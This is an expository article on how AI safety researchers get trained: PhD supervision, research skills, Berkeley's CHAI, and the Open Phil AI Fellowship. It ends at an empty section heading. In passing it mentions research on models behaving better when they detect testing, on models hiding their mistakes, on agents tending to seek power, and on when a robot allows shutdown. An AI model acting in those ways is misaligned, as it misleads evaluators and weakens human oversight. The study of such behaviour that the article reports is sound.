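# Doctoral supervision and the training of AI safety researchers outside PhD programs

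## What a doctoral supervisor provides

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its central part is alignment, the problem of making systems pursue what people intend. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours places most of the work on a spectrum from experiments on current models to mathematical reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

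Most scientists learn research by taking a doctorate under a professor who is formally responsible for their research and progress. This professor is called the supervisor in Britain and the advisor in America. For much of the 2010s, very few professors would supervise a dissertation on alignment, so funders, nonprofits and companies built other routes into the field: fellowships paid to the student, small grants for people working alone, and mentored programs lasting months. Each provides some of what a supervisor provides, in different proportions.

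### From admission to the thesis examination

In *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts a degree as a research doctorate if it requires a dissertation or an equivalent project and prepares students to make original intellectual contributions to a field.

Professors' help matters even before the PhD begins. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) says admission to a machine learning PhD depends mainly on publications and reference letters. For a decent chance at a top-twenty program he suggests, very roughly, one first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference) and one paper as about third author at a major conference. Applicants usually get the research experience they need by assisting an academic, who can then write a reference letter. 80,000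 Hours warns that this may take a year or two.

Once admitted, the student needs a professor who will take the project on. UC Irvine's *Roadmap to a Ph.D. Degree*, for electrical engineering and computer science, lists securing an advisor as the first milestone. In the University of Hawaii's electrical engineering program, described in *Doctoral Degree*, students must pass a qualifying examination by the end of the third semester or leave. Those who pass then develop a dissertation proposal in consultation with their advisor. Advisors seldom have to forbid a topic, because their lack of interest can be enough to deter a student. Chris Olah, who went on to lead interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, has met PhD students who reshape their interests into something their advisor will accept. The result, Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), is "ideas optimized for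 compromise rather than quality".

Funding also ties a student's topic to the professor. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* reports that 57.7% of people who finished American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 were supported mainly by a research assistantship or traineeship. Another 15.9% relied mainly on teaching, and 14.9% on fellowships, scholarships or dissertation grants. A research assistantship usually draws on a grant the professor won for a stated purpose, so the student's work has to fit that purpose at least loosely. A fellowship gives the student more freedom to choose a topic. In mathematics and statistics, a common background for theoretical alignment work, 63.1% were supported mainly by teaching, which restricts students' time more than their choice of topic.

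A supervisor also provides regular criticism, which is probably the part that people outside PhD programs find hardest to replace. In a 2024 essay that mostly gives Adam Gleave's own views, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write that testing a research idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is and explain why. A student who brings an idea to each weekly meeting therefore gets feedback every week instead of twice a year. They put the minimum for most people at about an hour every other week, and doubt that comments on a shared document every three months would be enough. PhD students also get criticism from labmates, senior postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the PhD), teachers and peer reviewers.

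How much of this a student gets varies a great deal. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, advised students against simply choosing the most famous supervisor, who will usually have little time for them. 80,000 Hours adds that applicants find it hard to tell a good supervisor from a bad one in advance, and suggests asking current and former students frank questions.

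Supervisor and student usually publish together, with the student's name first if the student did most of the work. Gleave and colleagues think this keeps the supervisor's and student's interests reasonably well aligned, because universities judge supervisors partly by how their students do, so a supervisor wants the student to publish well-recognized first-author papers and get a good job. One reader of their essay replied that supervisors have no strong incentive to put effort into training and apparently often don't. At the end of the degree the supervisor writes letters of recommendation, and is one of the few people who can say who had the idea for a five-author paper or who rescued a failed experiment.

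The British degree is shorter and has fewer courses. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from NCSES, gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program for Americans who graduated in computer and information sciences in 2024. Leike gave three or four years for Europe, but he said applicants there need a master's degree first, so part of the difference arises because the European figure excludes the master's. American students typically spend their early years on coursework and examinations, while in Britain, Canterbury Christ Church University's *Examiners for Research Degrees* (2023) lists no taught stage for the standard PhD.

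The two systems also give the supervisor different roles in the examination, though both require somebody other than the supervisor to accept the work. American students must satisfy a committee before they may go ahead with the dissertation, and usually another at the end. At UC Irvine, the advisor chairs the first committee, which has five members. In electrical and computer engineering at UC Santa Cruz, the advisor cannot chair the qualifying committee but usually sits on it. A British candidate defends the finished thesis in an oral examination, the viva, before at least two examiners, and the University of Liverpool requires one internal and one external examiner. The University of Birmingham's *Code of Practice Assessment of Research Degree Theses* bars the supervisory team from acting as examiners. At the University of Essex, the supervisor does not normally attend the viva, while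 the University of Sheffield lets supervisors attend and offers students a mock viva beforehand. British supervisors still have some influence. At Canterbury Christ Church University, for example, the supervisor nominates the examiners.

### Four skills

Leike said his team cared about a package of related skills rather than the PhD itself. *Academic chat* (2025), a conversation between two researchers, gives a longer list of what lies behind the visible papers and conferences: taste, clear questions, craft in writing and experiments, community, and the courage to get through setbacks. Four of the skills in Leike's package deserve separate treatment because people learn them at different speeds and from different teachers.

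Running experiments means writing code, training or querying models, and finding out why the results look wrong. People can learn much of this from courses, tutorials and practice. Replicating a published paper is a standard exercise, and Rogers-Smith quotes DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, which was to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A supervisor may add little here. Rogers-Smith calls academia a generally poor place to learn machine learning engineering, because fellow students are unlikely to be excellent engineers and the advisor probably won't put much effort into teaching it.

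Statistical and experimental methods make a result believable through fair comparison, enough repetitions and an honest statement of uncertainty. Statistics courses cover the theory, but researchers seem to learn to apply it to their own exciting results mostly because other people insist on it. Leike mentioned that the same learning algorithm, trained from ten different random starting points, can end with quite different scores. A supervisor who knows this will ask to see all ten runs rather than just one.

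Research taste is the learned ability to judge, before the work is done, which ideas are worth pursuing. It also guides smaller decisions, such as whether to spend a week on an odd result. No course teaches it directly, and practice alone is slow. Olah points out that if each idea takes months to test, a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste in a year. He suggests a faster substitute, in which the researcher lists ideas, a mentor they respect rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss their disagreements. The ratings are less reliable than experimental results, but a student can get dozens of them in an afternoon.

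Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, but was only 49% across all judgments. The experiment may understate what a good supervisor knows, because some raters had only six months' experience in safety and proposals from a single model may be hard to tell apart. But it suggests that a student who learns to predict one mentor's ratings has learned that mentor's taste, which another competent researcher may not share. Gleave and colleagues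 recommend learning to predict the judgment of as many good researchers as possible, and they see a student's growing disagreement with the advisor as a sign of progress.

Olah's article includes a comment from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thought that most of the errors in his research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to discourage them have no famous result to tell such a story about. He suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, but that others would thrive.

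Writing for critical readers is the last of the four. Courses can teach the form of a paper, but authors learn which claims are weak by having someone criticize them. The supervisor usually reads the draft first, then labmates, then conference reviewers, who have no obligation to the student. Gleave and colleagues think the pressure to publish teaches students to defend their work to machine learning researchers in general, not only to the few who already care about safety. Leike recommended practicing on other people's papers by asking what is good about each one, what should have been done better and how to extend it, then asking the same questions about one's own draft.

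Students learn the research skills that courses leave out through apprenticeship, which means working beside someone more experienced and gradually taking over the decisions. Leike listed the online courses, open-source tools and free papers that a newcomer could already use in 2018, and said that none of them really taught research skills. Gleave and colleagues write that junior PhD students in many well-run labs work closely with senior students or postdocs before working more independently. They suggest that students start in a similar way, spending the first year or two on other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety, and getting plenty of feedback on implementation, experiments and write-up. Meanwhile, students keep a list of their own ideas and develop the best into proposals of a page or two. They then move on to their own projects, and later perhaps to a whole research agenda.

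### Research leads and research contributors

Not every researcher needs all four skills to the same degree. A research lead generates and filters ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor carries out research that others designed. Suppose a lead suspects that a language model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The lead decides which experiment would distinguish this from more mundane explanations, and what to try next if the result is ambiguous. The contributor builds the test environment, runs the model through it a few thousand times and notices that a bug has been inflating the scores.

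Rogers-Smith, who copied this part of his guide almost entirely from the safety researcher Rohin Shah's career advice, says that leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. An empirical lead needs strong research taste and moderate programming skill, while a contributor needs strong programming skill and moderate taste. The two jobs overlap, because a lead who cannot execute will misjudge what is feasible, and a contributor makes small research decisions all day. In 2022 DeepMind had research scientists, who needed a PhD, and research engineers, who did not, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a member of technical staff. Most leads had PhDs even where they were not required, though by the guide's count at least ten people without one were doing a lead's work in April 2022.

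A field needs leads to find promising questions and train future leads. It also needs contributors, because ideas about safety have to be tested before they can protect anyone. The right ratio depends on how good the existing ideas are. Gleave and colleagues, who argue that a PhD is usually the best preparation for leading, regard leads as one of the field's key shortages and estimate that becoming one typically takes around five years. They also concede that if current approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them, which calls for contributors. In a later interview with Wiblin, Shah saw more demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, though he thought taste and conceptual ability still mattered.

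### Other arrangements

A student can have a nominal advisor, who signs for the student but does not direct the safety content of the work, and get the safety part of the training elsewhere or not at all. For example, a professor of computer vision might approve the yearly progress reports of a student who studies deception in language models, and even criticize the experiments strictly, while having no opinion on whether the project would make any AI system safer. Gleave and colleagues describe this gap as normal. They write that by default a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the outcome matters for safety.

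An external mentor is a researcher outside the student's university who guides the work without formal responsibility for it. The same student might talk every week to someone on an AI company's safety team, who can say which experiments are worth running but has no vote on whether the student gets the degree.

A short program is a mentored research or training program that lasts from a few weeks to about a year and awards no degree. Hasan Baig worked on the *TASTE* study during one, the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Baig and colleagues describe as a four-month fellowship in empirical safety research.

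An independent researcher works on a personal grant or savings, without an employer or a supervisor. An example is a software engineer who leaves a job, wins a six-month grant to study the inner workings of a small language model, and posts the results on an online forum. Such researchers get criticism before publishing only from people they have persuaded to read a draft.

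## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the shortage of supervisors before 2019

In the mid-2010s, a student who wanted a professor to direct the safety content of a dissertation, rather than just approve it, had few people to ask. The most prominent was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which aimed to turn mainstream AI research toward systems that stay under human control.

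Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center. Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators: the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

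Open Philanthropy explained its decision by writing that Russell seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. This is decent evidence that very few senior professors were active in the area, because Open Philanthropy had put a lot of work into finding out who was. However, a funder justifying a large grant has reason to praise the recipient, and "comparably senior" leaves out younger professors such as Dragan, then an assistant professor.

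Even Russell was short of money for it. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this was already committed or soon would be. He thought a center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant of roughly $1.1 million a year would cover more than half of the first year's spending and about a sixth of the eventual annual spending. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was stiff. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because it knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial money soon.

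The funder's staff recorded only a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have, in the opinion of at least one of the funder's technical advisors, a reasonably good reputation in the field.

### Professors, students and venues

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI risk, described a funding puzzle made up of "different chickens and eggs" in his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. A research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where people can meet and agree on which questions matter. Each depends on the others. Applicants rarely ask about a topic that no professor works on, so professors have little reason to offer places on it. Workshops could introduce them to each other, but professors and students organize most machine learning workshops.

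According to Dewey, a typical academic grant pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, and until then most of Open Philanthropy's support for students had come through such grants. A student whose professor had no interest in alignment therefore got nothing from them. Open Philanthropy was planning a fellowship for PhD students that fall. It was also making small planning grants to professors, partly to pay for long conversations about where their interests overlapped with its own, because Dewey thought the problems he cared about were somewhat unusual and hard to explain.

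CHAI could supply professors, students and venues together. Russell and Dragan had already taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, a few months before CHAI launched. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a doctoral student who became interested in the work through that course, regularly attended the center's seminar and later became a professor at Princeton. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another student, organized workshops on reliable machine learning at two of the field's main conferences in 2016 and 2017. Dewey cited the workshop series as an example of what the field needed.

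The center's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it moved online, according to *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). By then CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students, and Berkeley's admissions committee for AI was seeing more applicants who mentioned the center by name. The center reported these figures itself, and some of those students would have come to Berkeley anyway. The numbers were also small. A record six new PhD students joined CHAI in fall 2020 to study with Russell and Dragan.

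### Why a professor would decline

Nobody seems to have asked professors systematically why they turned such students away, so the evidence on their reasons is mostly indirect. Holden Karnofsky gave the broadest explanation in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy that made the case for funding work on AI risk. He wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but felt that the culture and institutions of their fields gave them little incentive to do so. He based this impression on many conversations. He also mentioned some signs of interest, including informal interest at private labs and strong academic applicants for a recent round of safety grants.

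Professors' lack of expertise was probably one obstacle. Karnofsky noticed fairly little overlap between people at organizations focused on AI risk and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Much of the thinking about long-term risk was therefore happening outside the departments where students took their degrees, and a professor who wanted to supervise it would have had to learn a new literature first. This may have led professors to refuse, but that is a guess, and some may have been happy to let a student go ahead without them. A mathematics student, commenting on another student's story of changing advisors, thought the conversation had been easier in mathematics because the advisors knew nothing about AI and had no real opinion on whether safety mattered. An advisor like that supervises the safety side of the work in name only.

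Worry about publication may also have kept supervisors away, but the evidence for this is weaker. Supervisors want their students to publish well, and a vague problem is hard to turn into a conference paper. The opinion essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggests that excellent researchers who already think the subject important may stay away because its problems are not concrete enough. CHAI's record is evidence against this explanation. The center deliberately sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, and from 2016 to 2018 it placed papers on learning human goals at NeurIPS, ICML and IJCAI. Those papers used the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and most had well-known professors among their authors. A student with a more speculative topic and an unknown advisor may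 well have had a harder time publishing.

The evidence on grants is stronger. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a grant competition with money from Elon Musk. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), this was the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, then still run by the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million available from Musk. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that some government funders were interested in the area but seemed heavily constrained. Before 2015, then, a professor who wanted to hire a student specifically for safety work had no obvious place to apply for funding.

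The 2015 grants were also a poor fit for doctoral training. They lasted one to three years, while an American doctorate in computing takes nearly six. The 37 winners received just under $200,000 each on average, and the organizers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought that the small budgets and the work of applying may have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw. Nearly 300 applicants still competed for these small grants, which suggests that at least some of the reluctance was financial. However, the applicants included lawyers, economists and researchers at nonprofits, and applying for a grant is a much smaller commitment than supervising a dissertation.

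The main evidence on reputational risk comes from David Krueger, who began studying deep learning in Montreal in 2013 and is now a professor there. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Krueger has campaigned on the issue for years and was looking back over more than a decade, so his account may be harsher than some colleagues' would be. Other evidence suggests that broader concerns, at least, were more acceptable. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records Dietterich, a senior AI professor at Oregon State University, saying that the AI community was concerned about potential societal risks from advanced AI. Societal risks include far more than extinction, though, and a professor could discuss unemployment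 or autonomous weapons without embarrassment while avoiding AI takeover.

The stigma was probably fading by 2017, when Dewey said that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. At a trial workshop for grantees and potential grantees, academics had quickly taken up alignment problems close to their existing work. This is consistent with many professors never having thought much about the subject, and fewer having considered and rejected it.

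### How students found supervisors

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley after a master's degree at MIT. He was already there when his research turned toward safety, so he didn't have to change universities. His advisors were Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, according to CHAI's *Spotlights*. With them he worked out a formal model in which a robot tries to help a person but has to learn what the person wants, partly from the person's deliberate teaching. A follow-up, the off-switch game, models when such a robot would let someone turn it off. If the robot is unsure how good its planned action is, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the action is bad, so the robot has a reason to allow the shutdown. The argument fails if the robot wrongly believes it knows exactly what people want.

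MIT had appointed Hadfield-Menell an assistant professor by the time CHAI (2021) congratulated him on his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university after a job talk focused on misalignment. If that is right, no major university had hired a new professor on the basis of alignment research when the students in this section were looking for supervisors. Those students depended on established professors who had become interested in the subject.

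Other students came to the center after starting research elsewhere. Rohin Shah, whose career advice shaped the distinction between research leads and contributors, began his doctorate in the theory of programming languages under Ras Bodik, then switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in fall 2017. Before becoming Russell's student, Daniel Filan worked with Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and two other researchers on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. They concluded that it would not, as long as it foresaw the consequences of the change and judged them by its current goals. Both students already had research experience that Berkeley could build on. Students whose nearest professors had never heard of AI safety were probably less likely to have such experience.

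Alex Turner's case shows what a student could risk by changing supervisors. He started his PhD at Oregon State in fall 2016 and was soon doing paid research on molecules. In his 2018 post *Swimming Upstream*, he describes an acquaintance hearing about his plans for safety work and asking why he was working on molecules. His advisor disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI and seemed unlikely to support a change of topic. Turner worried that no other professor would be receptive. If he left, he would lose his paid position and have no promise of funding after the summer, and he might have to take on serious debt or abandon the degree.

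Turner had not read any results in the field when he applied for a summer internship at CHAI. The application required a research proposal, so he read one survey of open problems, chose the problem that interested him most and ran some experiments on his idea. CHAI accepted him. Before telling his advisor, he asked for advice from friends, his university's confidential services and safety researchers around the world. His advisor argued against both the move and alignment research in general, but respected the decision and didn't take it personally. Turner spent the summer of 2018 working with Hadfield-Menell and a new advisor.

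The new advisor was Prasad Tadepalli, also at Oregon State. In 2022, Turner wrote on his blog, TurnTrout, that he would rather have been expelled than miss the internship, and that this gave him the courage to find an advisor who would "let me work on AI safety, funding be damned". Tadepalli went further and co-authored both of the papers that Turner discussed in an interview with Filan (2021). One proposes a way to make AI agents act cautiously, and the other argues that agents pursuing a wide range of goals will tend to seek power. The other co-authors included Hadfield-Menell, Shah and the CHAI researcher Andrew Critch, so Turner had, in effect, a supervisor in Oregon and several external mentors in Berkeley.

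By Turner's own account, this arrangement had limits. In 2019, at Berkeley, Filan suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner found the idea uncomfortable and went back to proving theorems. He later concluded that he should have dropped both lines of research much earlier, though he was still proud of some of the results. A supervisor with strong views on alignment might have insisted on the exercise, or steered him just as firmly toward a different mistake.

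Krueger instead chose a lab for its methods. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that an online course in late 2012 convinced him that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might lead to human-level AI within decades. Only a handful of groups worked on it, and he joined the one at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He was already worried about extinction, and thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have considered the question. He found that most of them had hardly considered it.

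One of Krueger's master's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that the concerns about AI in the press came from people reading too much science fiction. After Bengio sent the research group an article criticizing a public letter on AI risk, Krueger objected, and the argument ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers that nearly everyone he raised the subject with mocked him. He still completed his graduate studies with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville, according to his profile at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Although Bengio dismissed the topic, he could still teach Krueger deep learning and was apparently willing to argue with him at length. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to Bengio and several colleagues, and Bengio later became a leading advocate for reducing AI risks.

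Jan Leike's advice from 2018 suits a student in Krueger's position. He recommended publishing at least one paper before applying for a PhD, finding a supervisor with a lot of time, and going to the top conferences to meet future colleagues. The summary that Wiblin and Harris published with the interview doesn't include finding a supervisor who works on safety. Requiring one would have ruled out nearly every department in 2018, but Leike might have given the same advice even if safety supervisors had been plentiful.

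### Safety research under other names

All of this assumes that safety research means only work labeled as such. Many academics who would never have used the term were studying how to make AI systems robust (reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), how to interpret their inner workings, and how to teach them goals by example or feedback. Some of the 2015 grants went to such researchers. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon won one for AI systems that explain their decisions, Stefano Ermon at Stanford for systems that better estimate their own uncertainty, and Dietterich at Oregon State for systems that detect anomalies.

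Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much this work adds up to in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). The essay compares academia with what Leech calls "EA safety", meaning explicit work on aligning very advanced AI. Much of that work is done by people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the main alignment forum since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on the subject full time, and a roundup of safety research from 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. By comparison, Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

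The estimate multiplies that number by the share of academic work that is relevant to the long-term problem:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the fraction of that research that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share of AI research aimed directly at the safety of current systems, and SL is the fraction of that work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then assumes that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective per unit than explicit alignment work, and concludes that academia probably contributes at least on the same order as EA safety.

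SL multiplies both terms, so the result is proportional to it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.6%, or 540 researchers. The discount reduces this to 108, about the size of the group in the 2019 roundup. If SL is only 1%, the discounted figure falls to 11. Someone who thinks work with current systems has almost no bearing on aligning very advanced ones would set SL near zero and get almost no contribution, however large academia is. Leech acknowledges this and has little confidence in the particular figures, only in the claim that the contribution is notable.

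Some of Leech's other choices make the estimate conservative. Leech leaves out the best-known academic safety centers, including CHAI, and all research in industry and other disciplines. As a check, Leech also lists relevant academic work from the previous two decades, including methods for inferring a person's goals from behavior and for training models on inputs designed to fool them.

One commenter wasn't persuaded by the list, pointing out that Leech had named nine academic contributions from about twenty years, but also two from EA safety in 2019 alone that Leech thought more significant. The commenter guessed that EA safety had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount well above 80%, but still gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. They disagreed mainly about whether people trying to solve a different problem often solve this one by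 accident, and neither had much data on that. Leech was also describing academia in 2020, after several years of growing interest, so the figures for 2016 would presumably have been lower.

In the part of the exchange more useful to students, Leech argued that EA safety was short of people who could guide and train juniors, while universities had plenty. The critic replied that those professors might have nothing useful to say about safety, and that most people doing safety research in academia seemed to have advisors without very good ideas about long-term alignment. Both can be right. Before 2019, a student who wanted to study robustness or reward learning could find competent supervision at many universities, but one who wanted a professor to judge whether the work would still matter for far more capable systems had very few options outside Berkeley.

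Students could also overestimate the shortage. In 2018, Turner worried that no professor would be receptive, even though Dietterich had won a safety grant at Turner's university in 2015 and Tadepalli was also there.

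## The Open Phil AI Fellowship: funding students directly

When Alex Turner considered leaving his advisor in 2018, he worried about losing his pay and finding no other professor receptive to safety work. That May, Open Philanthropy made the first awards of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which Dewey had mentioned as a plan in 2017. The fellowship supported individual doctoral students in AI instead of a professor's project, so it could have replaced Turner's pay but would not have found him a receptive professor.

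The difference matters most when a student's interests don't fit the professor's grant. Suppose a professor has a three-year grant that pays two students to make image classifiers faster, and the funding agency expects papers on that topic. A student who would rather study whether a model hides its mistakes is asking the professor to spend the money on something else and explain the missing papers. If the student has a fellowship, the professor gives up only some time, a desk and perhaps some computing, and no grant money. A fellowship can also make it easier to switch professors, because the next one doesn't need spare grant money to take the student on.

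It is less clear how much freedom this gives students in practice. Strong applicants to machine learning PhD programs seldom go without funding, so most fellows would probably have been funded anyway. Students also do better with a supervisor who is excited about the project, whoever pays for it, and a stipend can't provide a supervisor who knows the subject. A professor who has no interest in alignment may be more willing to take a student who comes with funding, but may then be an advisor in name only.

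OpenAI later applied similar reasoning to computing power. Its Superalignment Fellowship gave graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students rather than through their universities, so the students could decide how to use it. It also planned to invite grant winners to a group chat with its researchers and others working on alignment.

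### Terms and classes

UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists that year's terms as a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for research, and full tuition and fees. Support ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. A student who joined at the start of the third year would get $150,000 over three years, before tuition, while a new student could get $250,000 over five. Most American doctorates in computing take longer than five years, so many fellows would have needed other funding to finish.

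*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the next call for applications, was a little more generous, offering the same annual sums for up to five years with the possibility of renewal. Current and incoming PhD students could apply, including those who already had funding but liked the program's mission and community. Applicants still needed letters of recommendation, so students needed the support of established researchers to become independent of a professor's grant.

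The fellowship was open to students interested in any topic within AI, and fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy published a list of suggested topics centered on alignment, but warned that it was not a literature review, since staff had picked the example papers from those they had read or heard about from researchers. Open Philanthropy strongly expected fellows to find relevant work very different from the examples.

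The fellowship was also meant to build a community. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. This may have mattered as much as the money to a student whose labmates had never thought about risks from advanced AI. But one or two gatherings a year provide far less contact than the hour every other week that Gleave and colleagues consider the minimum for mentorship.

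| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share accepted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | under 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | under 5% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | under 3% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | not stated | 11 | unknown | $1,840,000 |

The five-year costs are estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain, and two of the costs differ between sources. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the 2018 cost as $1,135,000, about 10% less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

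The figures for the 2021 class are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and a total of $1,000,000, but profiles five people. Good Ventures reports five fellows and $1,300,000, which are the figures used in the table. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of funding one more student, so perhaps one fellow joined late or gave up the money.

By this count the program supported 41 students for about $9 million, compared with the $5.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave to launch CHAI. The average cost per fellow ranged from about $167,000 in 2022 to $291,000 in 2019, partly because fellows were at different stages of their degrees. The 2022 average is also low because Open Philanthropy split the cost of five fellows equally with the Future of Life Institute, which had chosen them for its own Vitalik Buterin fellowship.

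Applications roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020, while the number of places stayed small. The increase is some evidence that many more students were willing to say they cared about the long-term effects of AI. It doesn't show how many wanted to work on safety, because anyone with an AI topic could apply and $40,000 a year was an attractive stipend.

### Who supervised the fellows

The published profiles for 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 cover 31 fellows. Twenty-two of the fellows name at least one doctoral supervisor, and together they name 29 professors. On a strict count, only four of the 29 worked on alignment as a main part of their research: David Krueger, then at Cambridge, and Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley. Steinhardt had written an overview of alignment research.

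These four supervised five of the 22 fellows, none of them in the 2018 class. In 2019 Dragan and Moritz Hardt jointly supervised Smitha Milli, who studied how a system can learn what people want when their behavior is irrational or strategic. Steinhardt was one of three advisors to Meena Jagadeesan in the 2021 class. In 2022 Russell and Dragan jointly advised Cassidy Laidlaw, and Krueger supervised Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar. The number for 2022 may be higher, because three other fellows were at Berkeley or about to start there and their profiles don't name an advisor. One of them was Adam Gleave, then in the fifth year of his PhD.

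A looser definition gives a much larger share. In the 2018 class, Percy Liang at Stanford advised Aditi Raghunathan, who wanted to make machine learning provably reliable against adversaries. Felix Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich worked with Andreas Krause there and Angela Schoellig in Toronto on robots that learn without breaking safety limits. Andrea Vedaldi at Oxford advised Ruth Fong, who studied the internal representations of neural networks. Open Philanthropy lists Stefano Ermon, who had won one of the 2015 safety grants, as an advisor to Pratyusha Kalluri in the 2019 class. All of these professors could probably judge whether an experiment in their area was sound, but perhaps not whether the result would matter for much more capable systems.

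Fourteen of the 22 fellows had two or more supervisors. Joint supervision is common in machine learning, so the fellowship probably didn't cause it, but it is one way to cope with the shortage of professors who know AI safety. A student can learn theory or experimental methods from one professor and discuss safety with the other. Milli's arrangement appears to fit this pattern, though a hundred-word profile can't show who gave the advice.

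These counts omit the 2020 class, which included Clare Lyle, whom Yarin Gal and Marta Kwiatkowska advised at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Clare Lyle named as Open Phil AI Fellow*, she wanted to develop theory that explains how well machine learning methods generalize to data they weren't trained on. Generalization matters for safety because a system that behaves well in training may not behave well elsewhere, but many researchers study it for other reasons.

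The fellows' descriptions of their own work changed more than the list of supervisors did. None of the seven profiles from 2018 mentions aligning AI or aligned systems, compared with one of eight in 2019, one of five in 2021 and seven of eleven in 2022. Langosco's profile lists alignment as his primary research interest, and Erik Jenner's describes a search for techniques that could work for arbitrarily powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's involvement explains part of the 2022 increase, because four of those seven students also held its fellowships. The word "alignment" had also become more fashionable, but a student in 2022 could evidently use it in a public profile without much fear of putting off a future supervisor.

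### The 2018 class

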